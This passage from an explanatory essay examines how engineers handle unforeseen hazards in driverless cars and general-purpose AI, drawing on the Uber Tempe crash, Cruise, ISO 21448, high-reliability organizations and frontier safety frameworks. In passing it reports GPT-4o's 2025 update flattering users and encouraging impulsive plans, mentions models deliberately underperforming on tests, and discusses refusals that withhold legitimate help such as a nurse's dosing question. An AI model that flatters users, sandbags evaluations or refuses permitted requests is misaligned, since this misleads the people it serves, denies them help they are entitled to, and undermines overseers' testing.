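Uber added jaywalking to the software's list of things pedestrians might do. Its other repairs would also help with objects that nobody had thought of. Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, phased out the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to soften a crash. It also switched on the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the woman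 in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Given this objection, the three cases are good evidence that companies neglect hazards their staff or the public already know about, but much weaker evidence that dangers nobody could have imagined are common. A company with a small safety budget should probably start with what its operators already report. Even a widely known hazard can remain dangerous. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes an open case from January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in Santa Monica.

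### What ISO 21448 asks of a manufacturer

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard for carmakers that addresses accidents in which nothing breaks. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on how well the equipment performs. For example, it covers a camera that works properly but can't see under the car. A camera that fails because of a loose wire falls under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

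It divides driving scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples based on the cases above.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an ordinary red light | Area 2: a stopped school bus |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd object that the car happens to handle well | Area 3: a situation that nobody has found yet and that would make the car do something dangerous |

The manufacturer tries to shrink both Area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and Area 3, the unknown hazardous ones. Tests and analysis uncover scenarios in Area 3, which moves them to Area 2, and changes to the car then move them to Area 1, the known safe scenarios. Engineers can check the sensors, planning software and brakes against each known scenario. They have no specific scenarios to test in Area 3, so the manufacturer has to make an argument about the area as a whole. ASAM's *Automotive Industry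 Insights* summarizes the requirement as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is "sufficiently low".

One way to support such a claim is to drive on many kinds of road and record how often a new hazardous scenario appears. If new ones have become rare, the Good–Turing estimate suggests that the scenarios not yet seen are rare too. Another way is to generate scenarios at random. The table of contents of a related standard, ISO 34502, lists an annex on random testing within set limits to find unknown critical scenarios (ISO, 2022). Both methods assume that the roads used later will resemble the ones in the tests, and random testing can only combine elements that somebody put into the generator.

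The manufacturer must also decide what counts as "sufficiently low" and whose knowledge makes a scenario "known". In Tempe, the staff who trained the operators knew that people crossing midblock were a hazard (Area 2), but the software's design made no provision for them. If a safety case classifies a scenario as known because one department has heard of it, the car could appear safer than it is.

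### Measures that don't need a list

In the usual approach to safety-critical design, as Dietterich describes it, engineers define the conditions in which the system may operate, list the known hazards, add a safety margin for each, and then optimize the system within those margins. He calls the result "robust yet fragile". It copes well with the listed hazards, but optimizing for cost or weight pushes the design towards the edge of what is allowed, where a small change in conditions can cause a new kind of failure.

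#### Limits on where and when the system operates

Uber allowed automated driving only on routes it had mapped, off highways, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. It did not restrict driving at night. A ban on driving in heavy snow protects only against dangers that come with snow, and someone has to think of it. A lower speed limit protects more generally because it makes almost any collision less severe, including ones nobody has imagined. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

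#### A safe fallback

In Tempe, the fallback was a human operator, who spent 34% of the roughly half hour that the car was moving on public roads looking down at the center console. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. In San Francisco, the fallback was for the car to pull over. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option.

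A fallback helps in unmodelled situations only if it depends on very few assumptions about them. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. Standing still requires fewer assumptions, although it would be a poor choice on a railway crossing. Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until the system has located every vulnerable person.

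#### Near misses

Dietterich gives a formal version of a near miss in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Take the state the system ended up in, s, and ask what would have happened if its state or action a few moments earlier had been slightly different. If the alternative outcome s′ would have been far worse, so that

U(s′) ≪ U(s),

where U measures how good an outcome is, then it was a near miss. For the pedestrian who jumped out of the way, the small change is that she stands still. A computer needs a causal model to work out what would have followed, and somebody has to choose which changes to try. A human operator can simply report that a person had to jump, which is why her reports are valuable even when the car's log shows nothing wrong.

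#### Monitoring after release

ISO 21448 has a chapter on monitoring cars in use and resolving the problems found, according to its table of contents (ISO, 2022). In Austin, though, much of the monitoring came from outside the company. Media reports prompted the federal investigation, and the school district kept its own record of incidents. If a car's software wrongly concludes that it may pass a bus, its log may show an ordinary manoeuvre, but the bus driver can still report the pass. However, people can report a danger only after it has occurred, and it was lucky that none of the nineteen passes caused an injury.

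### Learning from organizations that seldom fail

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophic failures are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others responded by studying organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, sets out five habits of these *high-reliability organizations*:

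- They believe that there are ways to fail that they haven't seen yet. They study near misses, and if nothing goes wrong they suspect that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations, and employ people with different backgrounds who will interpret the same event differently.
- A small group always follows what the system is actually doing.
- Teams practise improvising, so that they can deal with surprises.
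- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly goes to everybody instead of up a fixed chain.

The first habit turns a belief in unknown unknowns into a daily routine. It doesn't require anyone to guess what they are.

Cruise did nearly the opposite on the night of the collision. Contractors in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's response team in San Francisco initially classed the crash as minor. The company's crisis team didn't receive a message that made the dragging clear until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Staff didn't follow Cruise's written plan for such emergencies because it required too much manual work. Uber had used its operators' encounters with jaywalkers in the training course but not in the software.

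Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants. It also raised 2,451 false alarms. The system might still be safe to use in a control room, where staff could check every alarm, but an officer with the same software in a body camera has no time to check when facing someone who may be armed.

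Dietterich also suggests that AI systems should watch the people around them for overconfidence and complacency, and be able to halt operations. This is less convincing, because such a monitor would have gaps of its own, and a mistaken halt can be dangerous in an operating theatre or in the air. In his talk on high-reliability organizations, he gave autonomous systems an A for keeping track of their situation, a B for detecting anomalies and near misses, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising solutions. Today's language models can at least propose explanations and workarounds, so the last two marks are probably out of date.

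The evidence for the five habits is weaker than their popularity suggests. The researchers chose organizations with good records and looked for what they had in common, so the research doesn't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Aircraft carriers also repeat much the same operations for years, while an AI company may replace its main product every few months. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes how these organizations leave decisions to people on the spot while keeping goals and culture uniform. Such a culture takes long training. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same ideas to managing AI agents, which may be quicker to retrain than a ship's crew. Near misses are still worth studying, whether or not the habits explain the good records.

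### General-purpose AI

A driverless car operates within a map and a speed limit, but a general-purpose language model has no comparable operating domain because people can ask it about anything and connect it to almost any software. Developers mostly assess its most serious risks by naming threats in advance and testing for each.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. The measurability requirement excludes any danger for which nobody can yet design a test, though it is sensible for a company that has to decide whether to release a model. A second list, of research categories, contains threats that don't meet all the criteria,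 such as models that deliberately do badly on tests. The first version, from December 2023, had also committed OpenAI to a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 likewise sets thresholds for named capabilities, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

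The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The incident reports depend least on foresight, but they arrive only after the event.

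Safety tests can miss a danger, as they did in April 2025 when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although researchers had been writing about the problem for years. It went ahead with the release and began to withdraw the update three days later.

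As in Tempe, people knew about the danger, but the formal process left it out. In a high-reliability organization, the testers' unease might have been enough to stop the release. But the fallback of restoring the previous version of the model worked. It is a good defence against surprises because it doesn't require anyone to understand what is wrong with the new version. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download lose this option, because they can't recall the copies.

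Monitoring can also detect some misuse without a list of what to look for. Anthropic's Clio (2024) groups conversations by subject, and it uncovered a network of accounts that were mass-producing spam, although each conversation looked harmless by itself. However, a language model writes the summaries used to form the groups, so anything it leaves out stays hidden, and a very rare misuse may never form a group.

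The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and other scientists prepare for some thirty governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that wait for proof of a new risk may be unprepared when it arrives, while those that act early may impose measures that prove useless. The second edition, from February 2026, favours several layers of safeguards, along with efforts to help society withstand the failures that those safeguards don't prevent.

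### What caution costs

Suppose a car detects something it can't identify. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm if it is real and the car drives on, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is better on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + H).

If H is a thousand times C, the car should stop whenever p is above about 0.1%. Close to that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 stops would be unnecessary. The right policy can therefore produce a high rate of false alarms, so the figures from South Wales don't by themselves show that the police set the threshold badly.

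Uber's one-second delay was meant to reduce false alarms. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticized Uber for doing so without enough other protection. Carmakers also worried about false alarms in ordinary emergency braking systems. ISO (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, has an annex that calculates an acceptable false-alarm rate for these systems.

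Criticism of unnecessary stops can also push developers toward a system that is too ready to move. Before the collision, Cruise's taxis had repeatedly blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and the company was heavily criticized for it. Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged a design in which a taxi clears the road quickly after an impact.

With a language model, the cautious response is often a refusal. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal, so that she can stay well below it, may get no answer. The harm from a refusal is harder to see than the harm from a bad answer, because nobody files an incident report about advice that a patient never received. Delaying deployment can also cause harm that is hard to see. Cruise cites more than 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. If driverless cars could prevent a tenth of them, each year without the cars would mean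 over 4,000 preventable deaths, but test miles have to establish whether the cars can do that.

For a danger that nobody has thought of, p and H are guesses, so the inequality can't determine how cautious to be. It still helps to compare measures by how much disruption they cause. Making a taxi wait for a person's approval after a collision holds up traffic for a few minutes on rare occasions, which is worthwhile on almost any guess about what might be under the car. Keeping an entire fleet off the road is much harder to justify without better estimates, unless one of its cars has just dragged someone along the street and nobody yet knows why, as happened at Cruise.
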